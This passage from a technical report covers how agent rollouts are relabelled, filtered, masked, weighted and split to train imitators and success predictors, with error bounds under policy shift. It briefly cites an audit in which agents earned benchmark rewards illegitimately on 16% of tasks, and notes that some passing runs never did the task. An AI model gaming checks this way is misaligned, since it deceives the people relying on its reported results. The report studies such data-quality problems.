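3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new task that the run would satisfy, and a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks it. Both have to be sufficiently confident, and the writer gets up to three attempts.
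4. A program turns the accepted run into an example for imitation and a preference pair, in which the run suits the new task better than the original one.

For instance, if A left the reported bug in place but correctly fixed a neighbouring function, the run could become a demonstration of fixing that function.

Ding used GPT-3.5 Turbo to collect 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 tasks from WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks. The pipeline relabelled 71.5% of the failures with an acceptable new task. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 17.8% of the test tasks when trained on the successes alone and 26.5% when trained on the relabelled failures as well. Across four models, the gain over success-only training was 7.6 to 8.7 points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench, which tests the use of online services.

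Accurate new goals explain only part of this improvement. When Ding attached random tasks to the failed runs, the Qwen model still reached 20.4%. It reached 24.0% with accurate new goals but no preference pairs. The method also helped less as the agent improved. Two further rounds used failures from the newly trained models. The share of accepted runs fell to 68.4% and then 66.0%, and the success rate rose by only 1.4 and then 0.3 points.

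Relabelling the 3,000 runs took 26 minutes and cost $2.98 at discounted batch prices. Ding lists the training that followed at $4.20, but the stated 4.4 hours on eight processors at $1.05 an hour each comes to about $37. By that calculation, labels are a small part of the expense.

The evidence that the new labels are right is weaker. Annotators judged 97.1% of 137 accepted WebArena pairs valid, and 96.0% of 132 from ToolBench. With four invalid pairs in the WebArena sample, the true error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%. Ding's published algorithm also has a fallback that can accept a new task without the second model's check if the first model's confidence reached 80% of the normal threshold.

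One of Ding's examples of an accepted pair contains an error. The original task was to list which of a user's open issues on a GitLab project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for recent updates and got 8, then reported 8 open issues, none of them stale. The three missing issues were presumably the ones the user wanted. The new task asked for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted the run as a success because the full list had appeared on a page the agent visited, even though its final answer gave the wrong number. A model trained to imitate this pair would learn to answer such a request incorrectly.

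The company should also leave relabelled runs out of the training data for its success predictor. Each one counts as a success because a model wrote the task after seeing the result, so adding them would make A look far more capable than it is.

### Labels from consequences alone

Next observations can serve as labels without a judge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used them to improve an imitator in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. At each state s in a set of expert demonstrations, they had the agent propose K alternative actions, then executed each action a and recorded the state s′ that followed. They tried two ways of learning from these records.

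In implicit world modelling, the agent's own network first learns to predict the consequences, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(s,a,s')} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

It then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In self-reflection, the model is given what followed the expert's action and its own alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

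Both methods beat plain imitation for all three models on all eight benchmarks. On an online-shopping task, world modelling raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 41.8% to 60.2%. Self-reflection raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 17.2% to 32.2% on travel planning. Other gains were small, such as one to three points on search questions. Both methods did better with an eighth of the shopping demonstrations than imitation did with all of them.

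The gains also extended to unfamiliar inputs. In a household game, the 8-billion-parameter imitator scored 80.5% on familiar kinds of task and 63.3% on tasks that differed from its training data. World modelling raised these scores to 85.9% and 78.1%, cutting the gap between them by more than half. A plausible reason is that the agent had already seen what happens after actions no expert would take.

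Zhang and colleagues also treated the same records as preferences, with the expert's action preferred to each alternative. This gave smaller gains, and training collapsed within tens of steps. A preference label is correct only if the alternative is worse, but a state often has more than one good action. Self-reflection also relies on the alternatives being worse, and it worked best with only two to four of them. World modelling kept improving as the number of alternatives grew, because an observed consequence is a valid label whether or not the action was good.

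For the repair agent, consequences may take longer to appear. If A deletes a configuration file at turn 5, the next observation may be an empty line, and the tests may not fail until turn 20. A label that covers one step records the empty line but not the test failure.

The company has A's rollouts but no expert demonstrations. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) shows how to build next-observation examples without them by running the model four times on each task, keeping the highest-scoring attempt, and sampling three of its actions with the observations that followed. The company could skip the selection and use all 30,000 steps, though these cover only the commands A typed in the states it reached.

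## Filtering, weighting and splitting the examples

Before training on its 30,000 labelled steps, the company has to decide which to leave out, how much weight to give each of the rest, and which to set aside for testing. These choices depend on what the model is meant to learn. Dropping failed runs can help an imitator but would ruin a success predictor, which would learn from successes alone to output 1 every time.

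### Filtering by success

Developers who train a model to imitate agent runs usually keep only the runs that passed the checker, a method called rejection sampling fine-tuning. In *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent frameworks, and 40,820 runs passed all their tests. If Kimi K3 made one attempt per task in each framework, the filter kept 26% of the runs.

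Filtering changes both the actions and the states in the data. Write $Q^A(s,a)$ for A's chance of success after taking action a in state s, and mark frequencies within successful runs with a plus sign. When all runs have the same length, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_A^+(a \mid s) = \pi_A(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q^A(s,a)}{V^A(s)} \qquad\qquad d_A^+(s) = d_A(s)\,\frac{V^A(s)}{0.3}$$

where 0.3 is A's overall success rate.

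Filtering helps by changing how often each action appears in the data. Suppose that in a given state, agent A runs the tests half the time and edits immediately the other half. It succeeds 60% of the time when it runs the tests first and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the filter keeps only successful runs, A runs the tests in 75% of the remaining visits to that state. A student that copies these runs will test more often than A does, and can end up outperforming it.

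The drawback is that filtering changes how often each state appears. A state from which A succeeds 90% of the time becomes three times as common, while one from which it succeeds 3% of the time becomes a tenth as common. The states that become rarer mostly follow a mistake, so an imitator sees few examples of recovery. Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work through a command line, say that current datasets lack failed installations, version conflicts, wrong assumptions about the environment, and decisions to undo earlier work. They warn that filtering for success can remove the steps that would teach an agent to diagnose a problem.

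Narrow coverage can cause severe failures. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a robot policy trained on smooth, repetitive runs generated by a program succeeded 0% of the time. Adding noise to the runs raised the success rate to 81%, and two further processing steps raised it to 95%. The paper suggests that the original policy failed because it drifted into unfamiliar states, as in the racing game.

Filtering also favours easy tasks. Suppose A solves 40 of its 200 tasks on all five attempts, 50 on two of the five, and 110 never. Of its 300 successful runs, 200 come from the 40 easiest tasks and none from the 110 hardest. *AgentBank* (2024) describes this bias in data collected with GPT-4, where the training tasks were much easier than the test tasks.

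A run can also pass the checker and still be a bad example. *ReTerm* (2026) screens successful recovery runs for two faults: repeating a failed action three or more times without meaningful change, and breaking an explicit instruction in the task. Rerunning the tests after different repairs doesn't count as repetition. In some passing runs, the agent may not have done the task at all. Bin and colleagues cite an audit of five terminal-agent benchmarks, which found that an agent could earn the reward illegitimately on 16% of the tasks.

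*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filtering runs by outcome with filtering them by behaviour, for agents that train other language models. The agent trained on runs chosen for their behaviour scored 30.66 overall, and the one trained on runs chosen for their outcome scored 26.13. The outcome filter improved results in 8 of the 12 test settings and the behaviour filter in 7, but the outcome-filtered agent never completed a training run in two of the settings, which probably explains much of the gap in overall score.

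### Masking the loss

Failed runs contain good steps, and successful runs contain bad ones. Deleting the bad steps from a transcript would make later ones unintelligible, such as when an agent restores a file that nothing had removed. Loss masking avoids this by keeping the bad step in the input but giving it a weight of zero in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

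Suppose A deletes a configuration file at turn 12, sees an error, and restores the file at turn 13. With $w_{12} = 0$ and $w_{13} = 1$, the student learns to restore a missing file without learning to delete it. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) treats failed actions this way, but warns against masking every repeated command. For example, reading a file again after an edit can reveal something new.

Imitation training masks observations out of the loss because the environment produces them, not the agent. An environment model needs the opposite mask, which applies the loss to observations and not to actions.

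In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tested masking on the SWE-smith runs, 61% of which had failed. They had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step as good, unnecessary or harmful, and masked the harmful ones. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on different selections of this data and measured how many SWE-bench Verified issues it solved.

| Training runs | Issues solved |
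|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failures, with masking | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, with masking in the failures only | 32.2% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, with masking in both | 29.4% |

Training on failures alone gave the student about 90% of the improvement it got from successes, so much of what it learned did not depend on the outcome. Masking added 1.2 to 1.3 points over using the failures unmasked or the successes alone. These gains are only slightly larger than the average difference of 1.1 points that Slinko and colleagues found between two models trained with different random seeds, and they report repeated training only for the comparison on failures alone.

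The labels were also inaccurate. On 444 steps that people had labelled, Claude found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. The last row may be worse than the one above it because useful steps were masked by mistake. Labelling the 5,000 failures cost $660, so the company could label A's 700 for about $92.

### Three filtering pipelines

In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to repair planning problems written in a formal language called PDDL by choosing which of 21 specialised agents to call next. The teacher, GPT-5-mini, was limited to 10 steps per problem, and an exact validator accepted about 200 of its runs. They turned these into about 5,000 by rewording the problems and renaming their objects. A language-model judge then rejected runs with incoherent steps, leaving about 2,000.

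Mangannavar and colleagues then dropped every step that a fixed rule would handle in use, such as calling the syntax repairer after a syntax error. This left 12,000 to 15,000 pairs of a state and a choice, all from situations in which the system would consult the student. On one family of benchmarks, the student's success rate was 94.9% and the teacher's was 91.6%. On another, the student's was 88.8% and the teacher's was 51.5%. They credit the student's higher success rates to both the filter and the fixed rules, which the teacher did not have.

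The size of this dataset is misleading, because its 2,000 runs are reworded copies of at most about 200. Its counts also imply at least six choices per run, even without the rule-made steps, which is hard to reconcile with the teacher's average of 2.8 to 4.0 calls per problem on the benchmarks.

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) filtered individual steps. They ran three existing agents on 20,000 tasks in graphical interfaces, with four full attempts per task and 64 more that branched from earlier states. They kept the steps that critic models judged correct, from both successful and failed runs. The student's loss covers only the reasoning and action of the chosen step, with the history as context.

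Their final dataset has 800,000 steps, 10% of which show an agent noticing or correcting an error. In smaller trials, 10% was the best share, and the student solved 21.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. With 30%, it solved 14.8%, fewer than with no such steps. It also matters whose errors these steps correct. Bu and colleagues started with a dataset of human demonstrations in which 10% of the steps were people correcting their own mistakes. When they replaced those steps with corrections of agents' mistakes, the student's success rate after an error rose from 11.5% to 19.5%.

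The recovery test has 1,216 cases. Each replays a correct beginning, a mistake and the d steps that followed it, then hands control to the agent being tested. The table compares the paper's larger model, RoTS-32B, with an earlier model of the same size.

| Steps after the mistake (d) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% |

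Both models do worse the longer the mistake goes uncorrected, though RoTS-32B's performance drops less. The first column is ambiguous, because the paper elsewhere describes depth 0 as a correct beginning with no mistake.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* how a filter can change which actions a student model tends to choose. They collected 8,178 customer-support runs from GPT-5.5, of which 69% ended in an answer, 17% in an exit, 10% in a clarifying question and 4% in a handoff to a person. A model that always answered would match 69% of these endings but never hand a customer to a person.

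The filter removed runs whose text contained unsupported claims. Exits contain no text to check, so they always passed. Trained without the filter, the student answered 70.5% of test conversations and exited 15.2%, and a judge flagged 19.5% of its answers. With the filter, the share of flagged answers fell to 13.6%, but the student answered only 60.2% of conversations and exited 22.9%.

Stoianov and colleagues also used masking to stop the student from repeatedly making a tool call that had returned nothing, which it did in 5–7% of cases. They inserted such loops into some of the training runs, followed by the error message that the live system would give, and masked the inserted calls. Training the student to exit at that point gave fewer flagged answers (19.5%) than training it to continue the task (23.4%).

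### Weighting the examples

Weights can correct an imbalance without discarding data. Suppose a filter like this one removes 140 of 700 answers and none of 300 other endings, so the share of answers falls from 70% to 65%. Giving each remaining answer a weight of 700/560 = 1.25 restores the original share. Questions on which the teacher's answers were bad are still missing, because no good answers to them remain.

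A loss that weights all steps equally gives long runs more total weight. Suppose A's successful runs had stopped at turn 15 while its failures ran to turn 30. Successes would still be 30% of the runs but only 18% of the steps. If the loss adds up tokens, as in Slinko and colleagues' experiments, writing one 2,000-token file counts as much as 100 short commands. Dividing each step's weight by the number of steps in its run gives every run the same total weight.

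Long failed runs often add little to a training set. *WorldGuide* (2026) cuts failed robot runs shortly after the failure begins, because the robot tends to keep retrying and the repeats can interfere with training. Cutting runs this way would be risky for the company's success predictor, which also has to score late turns.

Easy tasks need a cap on how many successful runs they contribute. If the company keeps at most two per task, the 40 easiest tasks supply 80 of 180 runs (44%) instead of 200 of 300 (67%). *EvoCUA* (2026) adjusts the balance during collection, giving fewer attempts to tasks the agent already solves reliably and more to those it solves only sometimes. If the company trained a success predictor on data collected this way, easy tasks would be underrepresented unless the company weighted each task equally.

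### The effective number of examples

Steps from the same run resemble each other, so 30,000 steps contain less information than 30,000 independent examples. Suppose the company wants to estimate the predictor's average error from n steps, in runs of m steps each. If σ² is the variance of the error at a single step and ρ is the correlation between the errors at two steps of the same run, the variance of the average is

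$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

Statisticians call the bracketed term the design effect. With 30 steps per run and an assumed correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 30,000 steps are equivalent to about 1,900 independent examples. The company would have to measure its own correlation. For the copied outcome labels the correlation is exactly 1, which reduces the number of independent examples to 1,000. The formula is exact for estimating an average, but only a rough guide to how much a model can learn.

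If the company keeps only a few steps from each run, it still keeps most of the information. Two random steps per run have a design effect of 1.5, so 2,000 steps provide as much information as about 1,300 independent examples, or two-thirds of what all 30,000 steps provide.

Runs of the same task also resemble each other. If steps from different runs of one task have a correlation of 0.2, each step has 29 companions in its own run and 120 in the other four:

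$$1 + 29 \times 0.5 + 120 \times 0.2 = 39.5$$

The dataset is then equivalent to only about 760 independent examples. Running 1,000 tasks once each would have kept that number at 1,900 but lost the benefits of repeated attempts.

Ignoring these correlations makes test results look far more precise than they are. Suppose the predictor is right on 80% of 6,000 steps from 40 test tasks. Treating the steps as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 points, while a design effect of 39.5 gives 3.2 points. The company can avoid estimating correlations by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, and recomputing the accuracy each time. Stoianov and colleagues similarly resampled customers in their live trial, keeping all of each customer's conversations together.

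### Splitting by task

A test set should contain only tasks that are absent from the training set. Assigning steps at random breaks this rule badly, because the transcript at turn 16 contains the entire transcript at turn 15, so a predictor can match a test step to its run and output the memorised outcome. Overlapping windows from number sequences cause the same problem in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), which assigns complete sequences to one side of the split wherever possible. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) splits one dataset by row, but acknowledges that the result does not measure performance on new episodes.

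Splitting by run still leaks information. Suppose the company trains on four runs of every task and tests on the fifth, using the mix of tasks described earlier. A predictor could ignore what the agent does and forecast success only if most of the task's four training runs succeeded. It would be right on all 40 easy tasks, all 110 impossible ones, and 60% of the 50 mixed ones, for an accuracy of 90%. New tasks have no training runs, so this method wouldn't work on them. Always forecasting failure would be right 70% of the time, so as much as 20 points of the test accuracy could come from leakage.

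A predictor based only on task difficulty is easy to detect if each task has several runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses AUROC, the probability that a random failed run gets a higher failure score than a random successful one, with ties counting half. In its example, an agent solves one task from the Django web framework in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 when the 20 runs are pooled. Within either task, all runs get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50, the chance level. On full benchmarks, scores based only on difficulty had AUROCs of up to 0.945 when runs were pooled, but still 0.50 within a task.

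Splitting by task stops a predictor from memorising outcomes, but the predictor can still learn to recognise hard tasks. The same paper cites a model that reached a pooled AUROC of 0.841 on unseen coding tasks without observing any run. The company therefore needs to split by task and also to score separately how well the predictor ranks runs of the same task.

Published datasets differ in how they split examples. *EarlyEval* (2026), which predicts outcomes so that developers can end evaluations early, splits by task and keeps all partial transcripts of a run on the same side of the split. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of 12,536 runs for studying hijacked agents, includes runs from every task template in each of its training, validation and test sets. It acknowledges that its test measures performance on new runs, not new tasks.

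Related tasks can also leak between splits. Reworded copies should go in the same split as their original, and branches in the same split as the run they came from. Two bugs in the same repository may share enough code that the company should hold out whole repositories. Mangannavar and colleagues retrained their student without four of its eleven planning domains. Its success rate on those four stayed within about 5 points of its rate on the familiar domains for one group of problems, and within about 8 for another.

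The split should come before any filtering, rewording or reweighting, and these should apply only to the training tasks. A test set containing only successful runs would measure the predictor on easier states than it will encounter. With only 200 tasks, the company can also rotate the split, training on 160 and testing on the other 40 until each task has been in the test set once. Pooling the five results would reduce the standard error from 3.2 points to about 1.5.

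## How much error a changed agent can cause

Suppose the predictor's error on A's rollouts is 5%, measured on held-out tasks. Its error on B's rollouts could still be any size, because B might behave so differently that it never reaches a state like those in A's rollouts. The 5% figure limits the error for B only if B still acts much as A did.

### From different actions to different states

The total variation distance between two policies in a state is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. If agent A runs the tests with probability 0.50 and otherwise edits a file, while agent B runs the tests with probability 0.51, the distance is 0.01. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proves that if this distance is small, the difference between the states the two agents visit grows only gradually.

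Suppose the distance is at most d in every state, and write $D_t$ for the total variation distance between the states that A and B visit at step t. Both agents start on the same tasks, so $D_1 = 0$. Now imagine running them side by side. From a shared state, one can pair their random choices so that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − d, and the environment then responds to both in the same way. Each turn therefore adds at most d:

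$$D_{t+1} \le D_t + d \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_t \le (t-1)\,d$$

The average over a run of T steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)\,d = \frac{(T-1)\,d}{2}$$

The error at any one step lies between 0 and 1. If a share x of the steps moves to new states, the average error rises by at most x, which happens if the predictor was always right in the old states and is always wrong in the new ones. When the labels themselves stay the same, this gives

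$$L_B(f) \le L_A(f) + \frac{(T-1)\,d}{2}$$

With T = 30 and d = 0.01, the limit is 5% + 14.5% = 19.5%. A difference of one action in a hundred could almost quadruple the error.

The increase in error is unlikely to come close to this limit. B would have to do something A never does on 1% of its turns and stay in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, and the predictor would have to be wrong in all of those states. Even then, the increase would be at most 13.2 points, because some of B's departures would happen in runs that had already departed.

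For language-model agents, the limit is often useless. Their state is the whole transcript, so once two runs' texts differ, they never share a state again, even if B only phrased a thought differently. Two models that choose the same commands but word their thoughts differently can have a distance close to 100% in every state, and the limit on the error already reaches 100% when d is 6.6%. If the predictor reads only commands and outputs, the company can leave the agent's prose out of both the states and the comparison of actions, which may make d much smaller.

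The company can estimate d from A's logs, because the proof requires only the average distance over the states A visited at each turn. For each logged action, the company computes 1 − π_B/π_A, where π_A and π_B are A's and B's probabilities of choosing that action, or uses zero if B's probability is higher. If A had an 84% chance of choosing an action and B has a 42% chance, the value is 0.5. The average of these values estimates the distance.

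Developers more often report the KL divergence between two policies, which Pinsker's inequality converts into a limit on d:

$$d \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

To guarantee that d is at most 0.01, the divergence must be at most 0.0002 nats per action. At 0.01 nats, d could be 0.07, and the limit on the error is above 100%.

### Adding label change

For a success predictor, label change adds a term for the difference between the two agents' chances of success, averaged over the states B visits:

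$$L_B(f) \le L_A(f) + \frac{(T-1)\,d}{2} + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_B}\big|V^B(s) - V^A(s)\big|$$

At turn t, the agent still has T − t + 1 actions to take. By the same side-by-side argument, the two agents' chances of success differ by at most (T − t + 1)d, and this limit averages (T + 1)d/2 over the run. For T = 30 and d = 0.01, label change can therefore add at most 15.5 points to the 14.5 from covariate shift. The two limits sum to Td, or 30 points, which is also the limit on the chance that the two agents' runs differ anywhere.

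| Difference in behaviour (d) | Limit with covariate shift only | Limit with label change as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.5% | 8% |
| 1% | 19.5% | 35% |
| 3% | 48.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

A useful improvement to the agent can make these limits uninformative. In the earlier example, A succeeded 40% of the time after finding the bug, and B succeeded 80%. If 15 turns remain, d must be at least 0.4/15, or about 2.7%, and the limit on the error rises to 85%.

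The actual increase in error can be much smaller. In that example, the predictor's average squared error rose by only 0.08, although the agents' chances of success differed by 0.4. The predictor's output of 0.4 was close to one half, so its squared error was only 0.2 higher for a success (0.36) than for a failure (0.16). The average error would have risen much more if the output had been close to 0.

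### Imitators and compounding errors

An imitator's mistakes can lead to further ones, as in the racing game. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the total cost. Let e be the imitator's average chance of departing from the expert's action in states the expert visited, and let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1. The imitator's total cost J then satisfies

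$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e$$

where π* is the expert. The chance that the imitator departs from the expert at some point in the run is at most Te. After a departure it may be in states it knows nothing about, and the rest of the run costs at most T.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the cost does grow this way. A model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, with an error rate of e. In use, it receives its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes over T items is

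$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The formula describes a sequence built from two symbols, in which one slip inverts every later output until another slip inverts them back. With a sequence length of T = 30 and an error rate of e = 0.01 per step, the model makes about 3.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.3 if each slip caused only one mistake. Doubling the length more than triples the number of mistakes.

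| Length (T) | Te | Expected mistakes | T²e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 9 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 12.8 | 36 |

The growth becomes linear if one measures the error on the states the imitator itself visits. Call this error e′. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,e'$$

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. For a repair agent, reading the wrong file might waste one turn, so its u is about 1. Deleting the only copy of a file could ruin every remaining turn, so u could be as large as T, which makes the growth quadratic again. If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

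An imitator makes the same number of mistakes whichever formula is used to describe it. In Kääriäinen's example, 3.9 mistakes in 30 items is an error rate of 13% on the model's own inputs, and the linear formula gives the same total, uTe′ = 1 × 30 × 0.13 = 3.9. The advantage of the linear formula is that training can reduce e′ directly if an expert labels the states the imitator reaches. DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues propose, works this way.

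### Whether the quadratic growth is inevitable

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that imitators can often avoid quadratic growth without any new labels. The argument uses ρ, the chance that the imitator and the expert disagree at least once in a run. Both are in the same states until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting. If the expert is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state, a run without a disagreement loses no reward relative to the expert. Any other run loses at most R, the range of the total reward for a run. The expected loss is therefore at most Rρ.

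An imitator with a large ρ is easy to detect from recorded runs. If a candidate policy departs from a deterministic expert independently on 1% of steps, it departs at least once in 26% of 30-step runs, so 300 expert runs are almost certain to contain a step that contradicts it. A candidate has at least a 5% chance of matching the expert in all 300 runs only if it departs in no more than about 1% of runs, whether they last 30 steps or 300.

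Training chooses among a huge number of candidates, and some bad ones survive by luck. The guarantee therefore includes the size of the class of policies Π that the network can represent. With n expert runs, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The quadratic argument for training on n runs combined two worst cases: errors concentrated in a few runs, which are the hardest to detect, and errors spread thinly over many runs, which do the most damage. Under the conditions that Foster and colleagues set, the same errors cannot be both the hardest to detect and the most damaging.

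The guarantee has four conditions. The imitator must minimise the log loss, which penalises low probabilities for the expert's actions and is the usual loss for language models. Its network must be able to represent the expert exactly and use the same parameters at every step. The expert must be deterministic. The table shows how the number of expert runs needed for a fixed total loss grows with T when some of these conditions change.

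| Expert and imitator | One reward for the whole run | Rewards at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | no growth | linear |
| Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | linear | quadratic |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters | no growth | quadratic in the worst case |

The quadratic growth for stochastic experts becomes linear if no single action changes the expected remaining reward by more than a constant amount. Language-model agents are stochastic, but the repair agent gets one reward for passing the tests at the end, so it falls in the "no growth" column. In the worst case, halving the loss with a stochastic expert still takes four times as many runs, compared with twice as many for a deterministic one.

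Agents are less likely to meet the requirement that the imitator can represent the expert. A student probably can't copy a larger teacher exactly, as when the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the best policy the student can represent still errs on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, a student that minimises its number of errors can lose RTε, which brings back the extra factor of T. Foster and colleagues also give a guarantee without this factor, but it depends on the mismatch over whole runs, which usually grows with T.

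The experiments covered four tasks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its expert. For a walking robot and an Atari game, the horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps and the expert's total reward was scaled to 1. The imitator's loss did not grow with the horizon in either task, and it shrank slightly on the Atari game. The loss grew a little in a driving task, and more clearly when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences need a more complex expert, and a measure of the expert network's complexity rose with sequence length. This fits the theory, but it also means a longer task can be harder to imitate even when the guarantee holds.

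Under these conditions, asking an expert to label the imitator's own states cannot improve the guarantee for every class of policies. But Foster and colleagues construct cases where it helps a great deal, such as when the expert's first move is hard to copy and the correction after a wrong one is simple. They expect that such benefits arise in practice and that current theory is too coarse to capture them.

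Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, had already divided imitation problems into three regimes according to what the imitator can represent and what the expert visits:

- In the easy regime, the imitator can represent the expert, so enough data brings its error to zero.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, it cannot, but the expert sometimes visits every state the imitator will reach. No state is more than C times as common for the imitator as for the expert, and the extra cost is at most the smaller of TCue and T²e.
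- In the hard regime, the imitator cannot represent the expert and reaches states the expert never visits. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case without going back to the expert.

With T = 30, e = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 5, the Goldilocks limit is 1.5 instead of 9. The ratio C also limits a predictor's error under covariate shift. If no state is more than three times as common for B as for A, a 5% error on A's states can rise to at most 15% on B's. But for transcripts, the ratios for each turn multiply. If each of 29 actions is 1.2 times as likely under B as under A, the final transcript is about 200 times as likely under B.

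Errors can be rare on recorded data and still compound in use. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose model receives its own previous action as input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so a model that repeats the previous action predicts their behavior well. When that model brakes by mistake, the mistake becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking.

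Spencer and colleagues also found that standard benchmarks seldom show this problem. Given 25 expert runs per task, plain imitation scored close to the expert on most of seven control tasks. On the walking robot, for example, it scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. Its largest shortfall on the four robot tasks was on a four-legged robot, where it scored 3,353 against 4,186. Better optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results where earlier papers had reported poor ones for plain imitation. They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and can't test what happens in harder ones.

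The experimental support for Foster and colleagues' theory is weaker because their walking robot is one of the benchmarks that Spencer and colleagues had classed as too easy. The experiments confirm the theory where its conditions hold, but they provide little evidence about an imitator that cannot represent its expert. Both groups agree that quadratic growth in error is avoidable when the imitator can represent its expert.

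### MBPO: measuring the error instead of bounding it

Janner and colleagues faced the same problem with environment models. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), trains a model to predict the next state and reward, then improves the policy on rollouts simulated by that model.

Their first result limits how far the model can overestimate the new policy. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's error on the collecting policy's states and $\epsilon_\pi$ the largest difference between the two policies, both in total variation. Rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ per step, and a reward t steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ). If η is the policy's true return and $\hat\eta$ its return in the model, then

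$$\eta \ge \hat\eta - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The horizon is squared here too, because errors accumulate along a simulated run and affect all later rewards. With an effective horizon of 30, rewards between 0 and 1, and both errors at 0.01, the bracket comes to 53. The return can't exceed 30, so the formula gives no useful guarantee.

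Janner and colleagues therefore considered shorter simulations, which start from states recorded in the real environment and run for only k steps. The penalty becomes

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{(\gamma^k+2)\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

A longer simulation has a benefit, because more of the data comes from the new policy and less from the old one. But it also adds model error. Going from k steps to k + 1 changes the penalty by

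$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big[(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi) - \gamma^k\epsilon_\pi\Big]$$

This is always positive, because $\gamma^k$ is never more than 1. The best choice is k = 0, which means not using the model.

The pessimism comes from the term $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, which stands in for the model's unknown error on the new policy's states. Using this term means assuming the model generalises as badly as possible. Janner and colleagues tested this assumption by training models on one policy's states and continuing to improve the policy without retraining the models. They measured each model's error on the intermediate policies.

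The error rose as the KL divergence from the collecting policy grew, but more slowly for models trained on more data. Training on more data also reduced the error on the old policy's states. More of A's data might likewise make the company's environment model less sensitive to the change to B.

If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the new policy's states, replacing the pessimistic term with it changes the condition for a longer simulation. One more step reduces the penalty whenever

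$$\epsilon_{m'} < \gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$$

Suppose the effective horizon is 30, the policies differ by 0.05, and the model's error on the old policy's states is 0.01. Under the pessimistic assumption, its error on the new policy's states is 0.11, which is too high for a simulation of any length to reduce the penalty. If the error is actually 0.04, simulations of up to seven steps reduce the penalty, but at 0.06 none do.

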